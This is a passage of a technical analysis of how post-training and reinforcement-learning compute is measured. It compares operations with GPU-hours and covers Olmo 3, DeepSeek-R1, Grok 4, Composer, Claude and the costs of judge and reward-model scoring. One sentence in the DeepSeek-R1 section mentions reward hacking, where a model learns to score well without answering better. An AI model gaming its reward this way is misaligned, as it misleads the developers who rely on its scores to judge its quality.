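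For this one model, the post-training share varies 25-fold depending only on the unit and whether generation is counted. Most of that variation comes from switching from operations to GPU-hours. Counting generation raises the share of operations only from 0.3% to 0.4%, but it raises the share of GPU-hours from 2.4% to 7.9%. Knowing whether "post-training compute" includes rollouts is therefore of little use without also knowing the unit.

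Counting thinking SFT as post-training has the opposite pattern, multiplying the update share by almost six but raising the share of hours by less than a fifth. Supervised fine-tuning processed nearly five times as many tokens as the reinforcement-learning trainer, in less than a fifth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took. Midtraining makes the boundary even less clear, because the developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in its data. If midtraining and DPO were also counted, post-training would account for 11.8% of the hours.

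Post-training took 16% of the calendar time for the first 32B Think model, or nine of the about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues' cost estimate of $2.75 million is the price of renting all 1,024 GPUs in the cluster for those 56 days, so dividing it by the days spent on each stage would also assign 16% to post-training. Much of that time went on trying settings, evaluating checkpoints and recovering from crashes.

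The 32B Instruct model started from the same base but took only 7,128 GPU-hours of further training, or 0.6% of its total. Its reinforcement-learning trainer processed 564 million tokens, 1/33 of the Think model's count, because the answers were shorter and there were fewer steps. Morrison and colleagues report a 17-fold difference in energy between the two kinds of post-training. A single post-training share for "Olmo 3 32B" would therefore hide a large difference between two models with the same pretraining.

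GPU-hours are also a poor guide to how much each stage improved the model. Ettinger and colleagues' 7B model averaged 70.1 on a set of ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DPO added almost twice as much as reinforcement learning, though the final DPO run took 286 GPU-hours and the 1,000 steps would have taken about 7,000. These scores come from single evaluation runs, and the 286 hours exclude the compute other models used to write the answers that DPO learned from. More reinforcement learning did change the 32B model considerably. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 34.4 after DPO, 47.6 after the original reinforcement learning run and 68.1 after that run was extended.

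### More operations in the trainer, more hours in the generator

The common claim that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on generating answers is true of Olmo 3 in GPU-hours and energy. In operations it is probably false. If the policy generated about as many tokens as the trainer used, the split looks like this:

| Measure | Generator | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Counted operations | 25% | 75% |
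| GPU-hours | 71% | 29% |
| Energy | 88% | 12% |

The trainer performed about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations and the generator about 1.2 × 10²¹. Assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, utilisation over the reserved hours was 3.6% for the trainer and about 0.5% for the generator. Pretraining reached 28% by the same calculation. Estimating this run's operations from its GPU-hours at pretraining's utilisation would therefore give a total 20 times too high.

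The generator row assumes that the trainer used nearly everything the generator produced. Each token went through the trainer only once, so sampling would take more operations than the updates if fewer than a third of the generated tokens reached the trainer. For that to happen, the policy would have had to generate more than 56 billion tokens, and the system would have had to discard more than 37 billion of them.

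The published figures aren't enough to determine how many tokens the run discarded. Morrison and colleagues give a token count for the trainer but none for the generator, and Ettinger and colleagues' list of settings for the run doesn't include a discard rate. The run did discard some rollouts, because it used dynamic sampling to replace groups in which every reward was the same. DAPO, an earlier open recipe, generated three times as many prompts as each batch needed, to be reasonably sure of having enough useful groups. Oversampling at that rate would put a run exactly at the break-even point. Ettinger and colleagues describe their method as more efficient because it generates replacements only as needed.

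If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, all eight rollouts are correct with probability p⁸, so p would have to be about 95% on a typical prompt for two thirds of groups to be uniformly correct. The developers had removed prompts that the 7B model solved more than 62.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. They reused that selection for the 32B model, which must have solved many of the remaining prompts more often, and its success rate also rose during training. Prompts that the model almost never solves would produce uniform groups too. But about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where a judge model gave responses graded scores, so ties should be less common there. A discard rate of two thirds is possible but looks unlikely, and a log of all generated tokens would be enough to check it.

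Even at the break-even point, reinforcement learning would account for only 0.6% of the model's total operations. The number of discarded tokens could reverse the split between generator and trainer and still leave reinforcement learning with a small share of the total.

### Development runs and generated data

The 17% figure differs from the others because it covers all four models and every experiment run to develop them. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, which means testing settings and data mixtures as well as runs that failed, took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the project's total.

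| Stage, all Olmo 3 models | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 7.8% of the GPU-hours in the final runs. Its share more than doubles when development is included, because the developers spent about 11 hours on reinforcement-learning experiments for every hour of the final reinforcement-learning runs, compared with about two in pretraining. Those experiments took more GPU-hours than pretraining the final 32B model. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they have to run more experiments to find good settings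 for each new base model.

The right total depends on its purpose. An estimate of environmental impact, Morrison and colleagues' subject, should include abandoned runs, because they use as much electricity as successful ones. If the aim is to estimate how much training shaped the released model, most development runs don't belong in the total, because their updates never reached its weights. They influenced the model only indirectly, by helping the developers choose the recipe. The line between development and final runs isn't sharp. The developers tried four learning rates for the 32B model's thinking SFT and averaged the weights from two, so two of the four similar runs count as final and two as development.

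Morrison and colleagues compare their figure with an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI, who concluded from financial disclosures that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research compute spending at three major AI companies. Olmo's 18% falls within that range. The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate measures spending rather than GPU-hours and doesn't show how those companies divide development between pretraining and post-training.

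Even the 17% excludes generating training data before the runs began. The developers used about 4.9 million AMD processor-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning and DPO and to identify prompts that were too easy for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues keep these hours separate because an AMD processor-hour and an H100-hour represent different amounts of computing.

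At the 200 watts per processor that Morrison and colleagues assume, with the same allowances for equipment and cooling, data generation used about 2,030 MWh, compared with 1,947 MWh for all the final runs together. Counting only those final runs and leaving thinking SFT in the base, post-training took 6% of the energy. Adding data generation to both post-training and the total raises that share to 54%. This probably overstates the energy used to make the final models' data, since the 4.9 million hours may include generating data that the developers tried and rejected. Still, the largest omission from a post-training total can be text that a model generated months earlier, with no reinforcement learning involved.

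### How batching changes GPU-hours

Other systems also spend most of their time on generation, though the share varies. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 32-billion-parameter models with GRPO and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share rose above 95%. Zhang and colleagues reported up to 70% at the same 16,000-token limit.

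These percentages are shares of time, whereas Olmo's 71% is a share of reserved GPUs. Excluding the 75% of trainer hours spent waiting raises the Olmo generator's share to 91%, much closer to He and colleagues' figures. Generation's share also depends on when it is measured. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps, so an early measurement would have understated generation's share of the whole run.

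*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU-hours by stage for a much smaller project, which adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. The 8-billion-parameter model took 441 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, 47 for supervised fine-tuning and 14 for DPO. The 30-billion-parameter model took 1,256 for reinforcement learning, 107 for supervised fine-tuning and 115 for DPO. Reinforcement learning was 88% of the three-stage total for the smaller model and 85% for the larger, similar to the 84% for 32B Think when thinking SFT is included. The table gives one reinforcement learning figure per model, so it doesn't separate generation from updates. It also excludes Alibaba's pretraining, and all three stages would be a tiny part of a total that included it.

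Even for a fixed set of rollouts, GPU-hours depend on how many answers each processor generates at once. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, calculated the GPU time for one GRPO step on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, called DeepSeek and Nemotron after their base models. The step has 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 2,048 in total. Yang and colleagues timed the parts of the step on a single Nvidia A6000 GPU and scaled up the results.

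| Part of one step (A6000-hours) | DeepSeek 1.5B | Nemotron 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 64 per GPU, waiting for the longest | 1.60 | 2.46 |
| Rollouts, at the speed of larger batches | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| Forward pass to record token probabilities | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Updates | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| Rollout share, waiting for the longest | 69% | 61% |
| Rollout share, larger batches | 52% | 53% |

The published numbers are consistent with one another. For DeepSeek, 64 answers took 32 GPUs 180 seconds, which is 1.60 GPU-hours. In the larger batch, the GPU produced 3,327 tokens per second, so 2,048 answers averaging 4,472 tokens would take 0.76 hours. The same calculations reproduce the Nemotron figures, and the parts add up to Yang and colleagues' totals, within rounding.

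Batching therefore changes the GPU-hours for rollouts by a factor of 2.1 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Nemotron. The factor is probably larger for DeepSeek because its answers averaged less than a third of the 15,360-token limit, so most of its 64 batch slots would be empty while the GPU finished the longest answers. Nemotron's answers averaged almost two thirds of the limit. Sampling takes 20% of the operations in every case by the 2N and 6N rules, with the extra forward pass included.

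These are estimates for an idealised step. Yang and colleagues did not time a complete distributed run, and they left out scoring, communication between GPUs and the transfer of new weights. Including these could raise or lower the rollout share.

The last few answers in a batch can take up much of the rollout time. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, generated 256 rollouts on 16 GPUs. When no more than eight answers remained, at most one for every two GPUs, each was already over 40,000 tokens long. Those answers took 30–80% of the rollout time. He et al. similarly found that the first GPU to finish its share of a batch was idle for about 76% of the rollout period.

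Olmo's developers avoided much of this waste by giving a GPU a new prompt as soon as it finished an answer. They calculate that waiting for whole batches would have wasted up to 54% of the generator's compute. They also loaded new weights without pausing generation, and let unfinished answers continue under the updated policy. In two-hour benchmarks with eight GPUs generating and eight training, these changes and better coordination raised output from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. The generating GPUs went from using 0.3% of their peak arithmetic throughput to 1.0%, and from 13% of their memory bandwidth to 43%. Each token took the same amount of arithmetic as before but 70% fewer GPU-hours.

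Engineering of this kind can substantially change the post-training share. One pass through the 7B Think model's reinforcement-learning prompts took 14 days on nine eight-GPU machines with the older system, or about 24,200 GPU-hours. The newer system took seven days on five machines, or 6,720 GPU-hours. In a total that also includes the 7B model's shared base and DPO, that pass would make up 8.9% of the hours with the older system and 2.7% with the newer one. When the developers repeated the full 7B run on the newer system, it took six days instead of 15, and the model performed about as well.

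## DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Composer and Claude: shares and totals stated by developers

Most commercial developers don't publish stage-by-stage records like Olmo's, so outsiders have to estimate from an occasional total or ratio. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, shows how accurate such estimates can be, because DeepSeek later published the actual figures.

Soon after R1's release, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) that turning the base model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1 cost about $1 million in GPU time. Pretraining V3 had cost about $5.3 million, based on 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 processor at $2 an hour. By this estimate, post-training cost nearly 20% as much as pretraining, or about 16% of the total.

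*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) gave the actual hours in a supplement. Training a first model, R1-Zero, took 101,000 H800-hours, creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same price per hour. The two training figures match the reported hardware and run times, since 512 GPUs used for 198 hours come to 101,376 GPU-hours and 512 used for 80 hours come to 40,960. Erdil's $1 million would have paid for 500,000 hours, 3.4 times the published total.

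The published hours appear to include generating and scoring answers as well as updating weights. In DeepSeek's system, the GPUs generate answers, then run the reference and reward models over them, and then update the weights, clearing each phase's models from memory before the next. Rule checks need no model in GPU memory and run during the other phases. The supplement doesn't divide the hours among the phases, so the share spent on generation is unknown.

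### Two errors that partly cancelled

Erdil's operation count for R1-Zero was a product of six numbers:

8,000 updates × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²³

Pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Erdil's estimate included rollouts. It used eight operations per parameter and token, four for generation and four for the backward pass. Generation took four because, at these lengths, V3's attention mechanism needs about as much arithmetic as the model's weights. Erdil let generation double as the update's forward pass and left out the reference model. Adding a separate forward pass and the reference model would raise the count from eight to about 12.

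That omission was small compared with the error in the number of rollouts. Erdil had no figures for questions per step or answers per question, so took both from DeepSeek's earlier work. A fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, gives the actual settings.

| | Erdil's estimate | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
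| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Erdil named the number of questions as the biggest uncertainty, but the alternative he mentioned would only have halved the total. The real number of rollouts per update was 128 times smaller than he assumed. A misreading may explain most of this difference. In the R1 report, a "batch size" of 512 means 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. If the 1,024 in the earlier work was also a number of rollouts, Erdil mistook it for a number of questions and wrongly multiplied it by 64, which would leave only a factor of two unexplained.

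R1-Zero's training run used a hundredth of the rollouts Erdil had assumed but still took a fifth of the GPU-hours he had estimated, because he had also assumed that reinforcement learning would use the processors as efficiently as pretraining did. He put V3's pretraining at 23% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as he assumed, the run took about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations by his method, and its utilisation was about 1.2%. Erdil had calculated that reinforcement learning would take as much GPU time as pretraining only if utilisation fell to around 5%, and he judged such low figures unrealistic. Actual utilisation was probably even lower, but the run still took little GPU time because it used so few rollouts.

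The 1.2% utilisation estimate is uncertain because it assumes an average answer of 4,000 tokens, and the actual average was probably higher. Answers became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. An average of 12,000 tokens would put utilisation at 3.5%, not counting the extra attention arithmetic in longer answers.

The schedule makes low utilisation plausible. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, using each answer once. The run therefore had 650 rounds of generation, averaging 18 minutes each, including scoring and updates. Each round produced only 16 answers per GPU, far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. Erdil said DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the original length limit takes 11 minutes, and one at the doubled limit takes 22, so a few very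 long answers per round could have determined how long the whole run took. DeepSeek used speculative decoding to shorten that wait, so the real speed may have been higher.

At 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 0.2% as many operations as pretraining, and at 12,000 it used about 0.6%. It used 3.8% as many GPU-hours. At the shorter length, the share measured in GPU-hours is about twenty times the share measured in operations, which is close to the ratio for Olmo 3.

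### Whether R1-Zero counts towards R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the V3 base model, with rule-based rewards and no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. Guo and colleagues describe how, for R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write new examples, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned again on a larger set. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

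R1's weights therefore include none of R1-Zero's updates. According to Erdil, DeepSeek did clean up some of R1-Zero's answers and include them among R1's first fine-tuning examples.

| What counts as post-training | H800-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1 and data creation | 46,000 | 1.7% |
| R1, data creation and R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.2% |
| Erdil's estimate | 500,000 | 16% |

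The base for these shares is 2.66 million hours of pretraining. DeepSeek's total for V3, about 2.8 million hours, also includes long-context training and V3's brief post-training. Using that total instead lowers the first three shares by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The 5.2% figure is a better measure of the compute DeepSeek used to get from V3 to R1, because the recipe used R1-Zero's answers. The 1.5% figure better describes the training that updated R1's weights. Neither includes DeepSeek's preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on another type of GPU.

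R1's last stage shows that training hours can be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, about a sixth as many as R1-Zero's training, and used rewards from preference models only in the final 400. Over the stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics scores barely changed. The quality of the reward limited how much compute was useful in the preference phase. DeepSeek kept that phase short because more of it could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without answering better.

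Press coverage blurred the distinction between the models. In *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, CTV News carried a Reuters report that described R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 80 hours cost $82,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. The other $212,000 in the headline paid for R1-Zero and data creation, and the total excludes V3's pretraining.

DeepSeek has since spent more on post-training. It reported that the post-training budget of V3.2, released in December 2025, exceeded 10% of pretraining cost. If "cost" means GPU-hours and V3.2's pretraining took as many as V3's, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times the total for R1 and R1-Zero. At R1-Zero's utilisation, those hours could still amount to well under 1% of pretraining's operations.

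### Grok 4 and Composer 1.5

Two other companies have claimed much larger shares. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 had taken more compute than pretraining the base model. Neither company said how it counted compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues cite the Grok 4 announcement in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* when they call reinforcement learning "the new scaling frontier", a description that could be right whichever unit of compute xAI used.

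The unit matters a great deal for anything more precise. Suppose reinforcement learning and pretraining used equal compute in one unit. Its share in the other unit then depends on how efficiently it used the processors:

| Utilisation in reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Share of operations, if GPU-hours were equal | Share of GPU-hours, if operations were equal |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth, as for Olmo 3 | 5% | 95% |
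| One quarter | 20% | 80% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |

The same chart could therefore describe a model that used 95% of its operations for pretraining or one that used 95% of its GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. For Composer 1.5 the figures are lower limits, because Cursor said that post-training used more compute than pretraining.

The readings also imply very different numbers of rollouts. For a model the size of V3, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, equal operations would require about 11 trillion rollout tokens, counting 8N operations per token for sampling and one update. That is over 500 times R1-Zero's 21 billion (at 4,000 tokens per answer). Equal GPU-hours at R1-Zero's utilisation would require about 560 billion rollout tokens, or 26 times R1-Zero's total.

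If either company counted operations, it might have counted only the updates. If those updates used as much compute as pretraining, adding the sampling would raise reinforcement learning's share of the total from 50% to 57% when every sampled token reaches the trainer, and to 81% when only a tenth do. A company that counted GPU-hours would be more likely to include rollouts automatically, because the processors that generate them are on the same bill as those that run the updates.

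Cursor's comparison is also harder if another developer pretrained the base model. Cursor would know its own GPU-hours precisely but might have to calculate the pretraining compute from the model's size and token count. Comparing the two would require assuming a utilisation rate, with the same risk of a twentyfold error as for Olmo 3.

If both claims refer to GPU-hours, they imply a much smaller jump from published practice, so that is the safer assumption. But large companies may have raised utilisation well above R1-Zero's and Olmo's. Counts of the tokens each policy generated, and of those the trainer used, would largely settle which reading is correct.

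### Claude models under 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic has published a ceiling on total compute rather than a share. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most of the models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

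backslashN linked to a further post by McCandlish, describing it as clarifying that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) gives a longer account of McCandlish's argument that recent gains owe much to better algorithms, but no counting rule. It is unclear whether "reinforcement learning" here means the whole process or only the weight updates.

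How much that matters depends on two numbers that Anthropic has not given. Let s be the share of the stated total that went on reinforcement-learning updates, and f the fraction of sampled tokens that reached the trainer. If the total left out sampling, adding it would multiply the total by 1 + s/(3f), assuming one pass over each token:

| Updates' share of stated total (s) | Every token used | One third used | One tenth used |
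|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.50 | 2.67 |

Scoring every rollout with a reward model as large as the policy would double the compute that sampling adds. A model with a stated total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore cross 10²⁶ once sampling is included, if gradient updates made up half of that total. A model at 4 × 10²⁵ would cross only if it also used heavy filtering or compute-intensive scoring. For models that used "far fewer" operations, the statement probably holds under either rule.

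A total in operations is a poor guide to processor time, though. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million GPU-hours. If half of the operations were reinforcement learning at 2% utilisation, the same total would take about 730 million GPU-hours, 95% of them for reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore spend heavily on reinforcement learning and still stay under 10²⁶ operations.

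Outside estimates of Claude's compute also depend on the number format they assume. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov wrote that he had guessed an earlier Claude Opus model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Anthropic's statement, he halved the number of processors and supposed that the training used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed on those chips. Readers can't tell which format was used from an operation total alone, since Epoch AI, for example, counts an operation the same at any precision.

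Epoch AI's database also has separate columns for fine-tuning compute and training compute. If an outside estimate covers only pretraining and Anthropic's total covers everything, the estimate's error is larger than the difference between the two figures.

Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not "a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 releases stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

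### What Anthropic's allocation figures add

The other disclosure that week doesn't show how compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the record would look the same whether that stage took 1% of the compute or 60%.

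In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures of AI development, including the allocation of compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute, and research and development carried out by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

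Those categories divide compute by purpose or by who directs the work, and either kind can include any stage of training. A safety project might pretrain a small model, run reinforcement learning on a large one, or only sample answers to evaluate. An AI agent might direct any of these. The 6% and 12% therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on post-training's share.

Even a split of that week's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning would be hard to apply to a released model. The week might fall during a pretraining run or between two. Most research compute also probably goes to work other than final training runs, as it did for Olmo 3 and at the companies Epoch AI examined.

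Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor such measures. With that access, they could find out whether the 10²⁶ figure includes rollouts, and Anthropic would not have to publish its recipe. For each model, they would need the number of operations in pretraining, tokens sampled, tokens trained on, and operations used in scoring.

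## Rule checks, reward models and judges: what scoring costs

Scoring can take anywhere from almost none to most of a run's operations, depending on what assigns the rewards. Rule checks take the fewest. Cheng and colleagues first trained their Cantonese models on school arithmetic, with programs checking the answer, its format and its language. Over 150 steps of 128 rollouts each, the checks took 0.003 hours, or about half a millisecond per rollout. The whole run took 2.71 hours for the smaller model and 4.02 hours for the larger.

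A reward model processes each finished answer once, using two operations per parameter per token. Scoring usually takes a smaller share of GPU time than of operations, but few people have measured its time separately. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites a study in which generation took over 85% of step time and the update roughly 10%, leaving at most about 5% for scoring and everything else.

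A judge that writes out its reasoning has to read the answer and then generate text of its own, and developers often ask for several judgements of the same answer:

scoring operations per rollout = 2M × k × (T + J)

Here k is the number of judgements, T the number of tokens the judge reads and J the number it writes. Suppose a policy with 10 billion parameters generates 2,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, and the trainer uses each rollout once. Suppose also that any scoring model has as many parameters as the policy, and that the judge writes 2,000 tokens per judgement.

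| Scorer | Sampling and update | Scoring | Scoring share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | almost none | about 0% |
| Reward model | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 20% |
| Judge, one judgement | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 43% |
| Judge, four judgements | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 75% |

With four judgements, scoring takes three times as many operations as sampling and updating together, or 75% of the total. Storing the judge's computation on the answer and reusing it for all four judgements would only reduce that share to 69%. Without this reuse, a judge a third the size of the policy would make scoring take as many operations as sampling and updating together.

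Sampling and scoring together take 81% of the operations in this recipe, so the common claim about reinforcement learning holds even when compute is counted in operations. Scoring would probably take a larger share of GPU time than of operations, because the judge generates eight tokens for every token the policy generates, and generation is the slow part.

### What judges cost in training runs

A judge can use a lot of compute even if it outputs almost nothing. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on science questions. Each question came with a rubric of about 7.5 criteria, such as stating a particular fact or avoiding a particular mistake. An 8-billion-parameter judge checked each criterion in a separate call, with instructions to output only a 0 or a 1.

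The judge therefore read every answer about 7.5 times. Excluding the text of the questions and criteria, this required 120 billion operations per answer token, compared with 40 billion for sampling, the reference model and the update combined. By this estimate, scoring took 75% of the operations, the same share as in the example with four long judgements.

In a matched run, Xie and colleagues replaced the judge with a probe, a small linear classifier that uses a frozen language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The probe generates no text. By the same calculation, scoring accounts for 39% of operations when the frozen model has 1.7 billion parameters.

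The order of the prompt also affects how much compute scoring takes, because a system can reuse stored computation only for the part of a prompt that matches the start of an earlier one. The judge's prompt put the criterion before the answer, so the judge had to process the answer again for every criterion. The probe's prompt put the answer first, and if the system stored and reused the computation for that part, scoring would fall to about 8%.

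| | 1.7B probe | 8B judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total scoring time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Length of the run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |
| Policy's final rubric score | 0.643 | 0.594 | |

Scoring time here is the sum of many calls that ran in parallel, so it can exceed the length of the run and is not a count of GPU-hours. The judge has only 4.7 times as many parameters as the probe's model, so the rest of the tenfold difference probably comes from generating verdicts token by token. The policy trained with the probe scored higher, but the evaluation used 100 questions and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that using the probe did no visible harm.

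Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, used a judge that compares two answers and gives its reasons before naming the better one. The policy and the judge each had 8 billion parameters, and the policy generated eight rollouts per prompt. In the baseline, the judge compared each rollout with one reference answer, and its probability of preferring the rollout became the reward. They also tried counting wins instead, either by comparing every rollout with every other or by comparing each rollout with eight fixed answers, called anchors. In addition, they tried a majority vote of eight judgements for each comparison.

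| Scorer | Judgements per prompt | Hours | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 8 | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Judge, one reference answer | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Judge, all pairs | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Judge, all pairs, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Judge, anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Judge, anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

The judgement counts, calculated from Wang and colleagues' formulas and settings, barely correlate with the hours taken. The anchor method needs more than twice as many judgements as the all-pairs method but took less time. Wang and colleagues present it as needing fewer comparisons, which is true for large groups with few anchors but not for eight rollouts and eight anchors. Voting multiplied the number of judgements by eight but added only 1.2 hours. Either the eight GPUs that ran the judge had a lot of spare capacity, or the system made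 fewer queries than the formulas imply.

Elapsed time can therefore fail to reflect most of the scoring. At 512 judgements per prompt, the judge makes 64 per rollout. If each were only 200 tokens long, the judge would write 12,800 tokens per rollout. Writing them would take as many operations as sampling and updating on a 3,200-token rollout, not counting the tokens the judge reads.

Scoring can also consist mostly of generating answers. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to write ideas for solving a problem. A larger frozen model attempts the problem 128 times using each set of ideas, and a judge marks the attempts to score the set. Eight sets per problem require 1,024 attempts and 1,024 judge calls. In a typical step of 413 seconds, the attempts took about 300 seconds and the judging 85. The small model's sampling took 18 seconds and its update 10.

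Scoring therefore took 93% of the step, although most of the step would count as text generation if classified only by type of work. A rule that counted the policy's rollouts and updates but not scoring would omit that 93%.

### What more judging buys

Each additional judgement tends to help less than the one before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria for a question. In a single judgement, it can critique several answers and give each a score from 1 to 10. To use more compute, they sampled several judgements and added up the scores. They also trained a second model of the same size to read the judgements and discard the weaker half.

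| Judgements | Average benchmark score | With the weaker half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from one judgement to eight added 2.7 points, and going from eight to 32 added another 0.4. Filtering eight judgements worked better than adding up 32. The filter reads everything the judge reads and writes, which roughly doubles the operations per judgement, so filtering eight took about half the compute of adding up 32.

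Liu and colleagues also found that 32 votes from this judge roughly matched a single judgement from a version built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of them per token, so the 32 votes take about 23 times as many operations if the judgements are equally long. They still present the result as an advantage over training larger models.

These scores measure how well the judge picks the better answer. Liu and colleagues did not use the judge to train a policy in these tests. They warn that such judges are much less efficient than ordinary reward models, which limits their use in large reinforcement-learning runs. They note that sampling eight judgements in parallel adds little delay, but it still takes the extra operations.

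Wang and colleagues tested whether more judging improves the policy. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the baseline policy scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the baseline used as many judgements as the ranking methods, it scored 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. The ranking methods reached about 36, so most of the gain came from how the system turned judgements into rewards, and very little from the extra compute. AlpacaEval relies on a judge, so a policy could gain there by matching judges' general preferences. However, the best ranking method with the 8-billion-parameter judge also raised the policy's score on a mathematics test from 41.2 to 48.6.

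### Accuracy and strength

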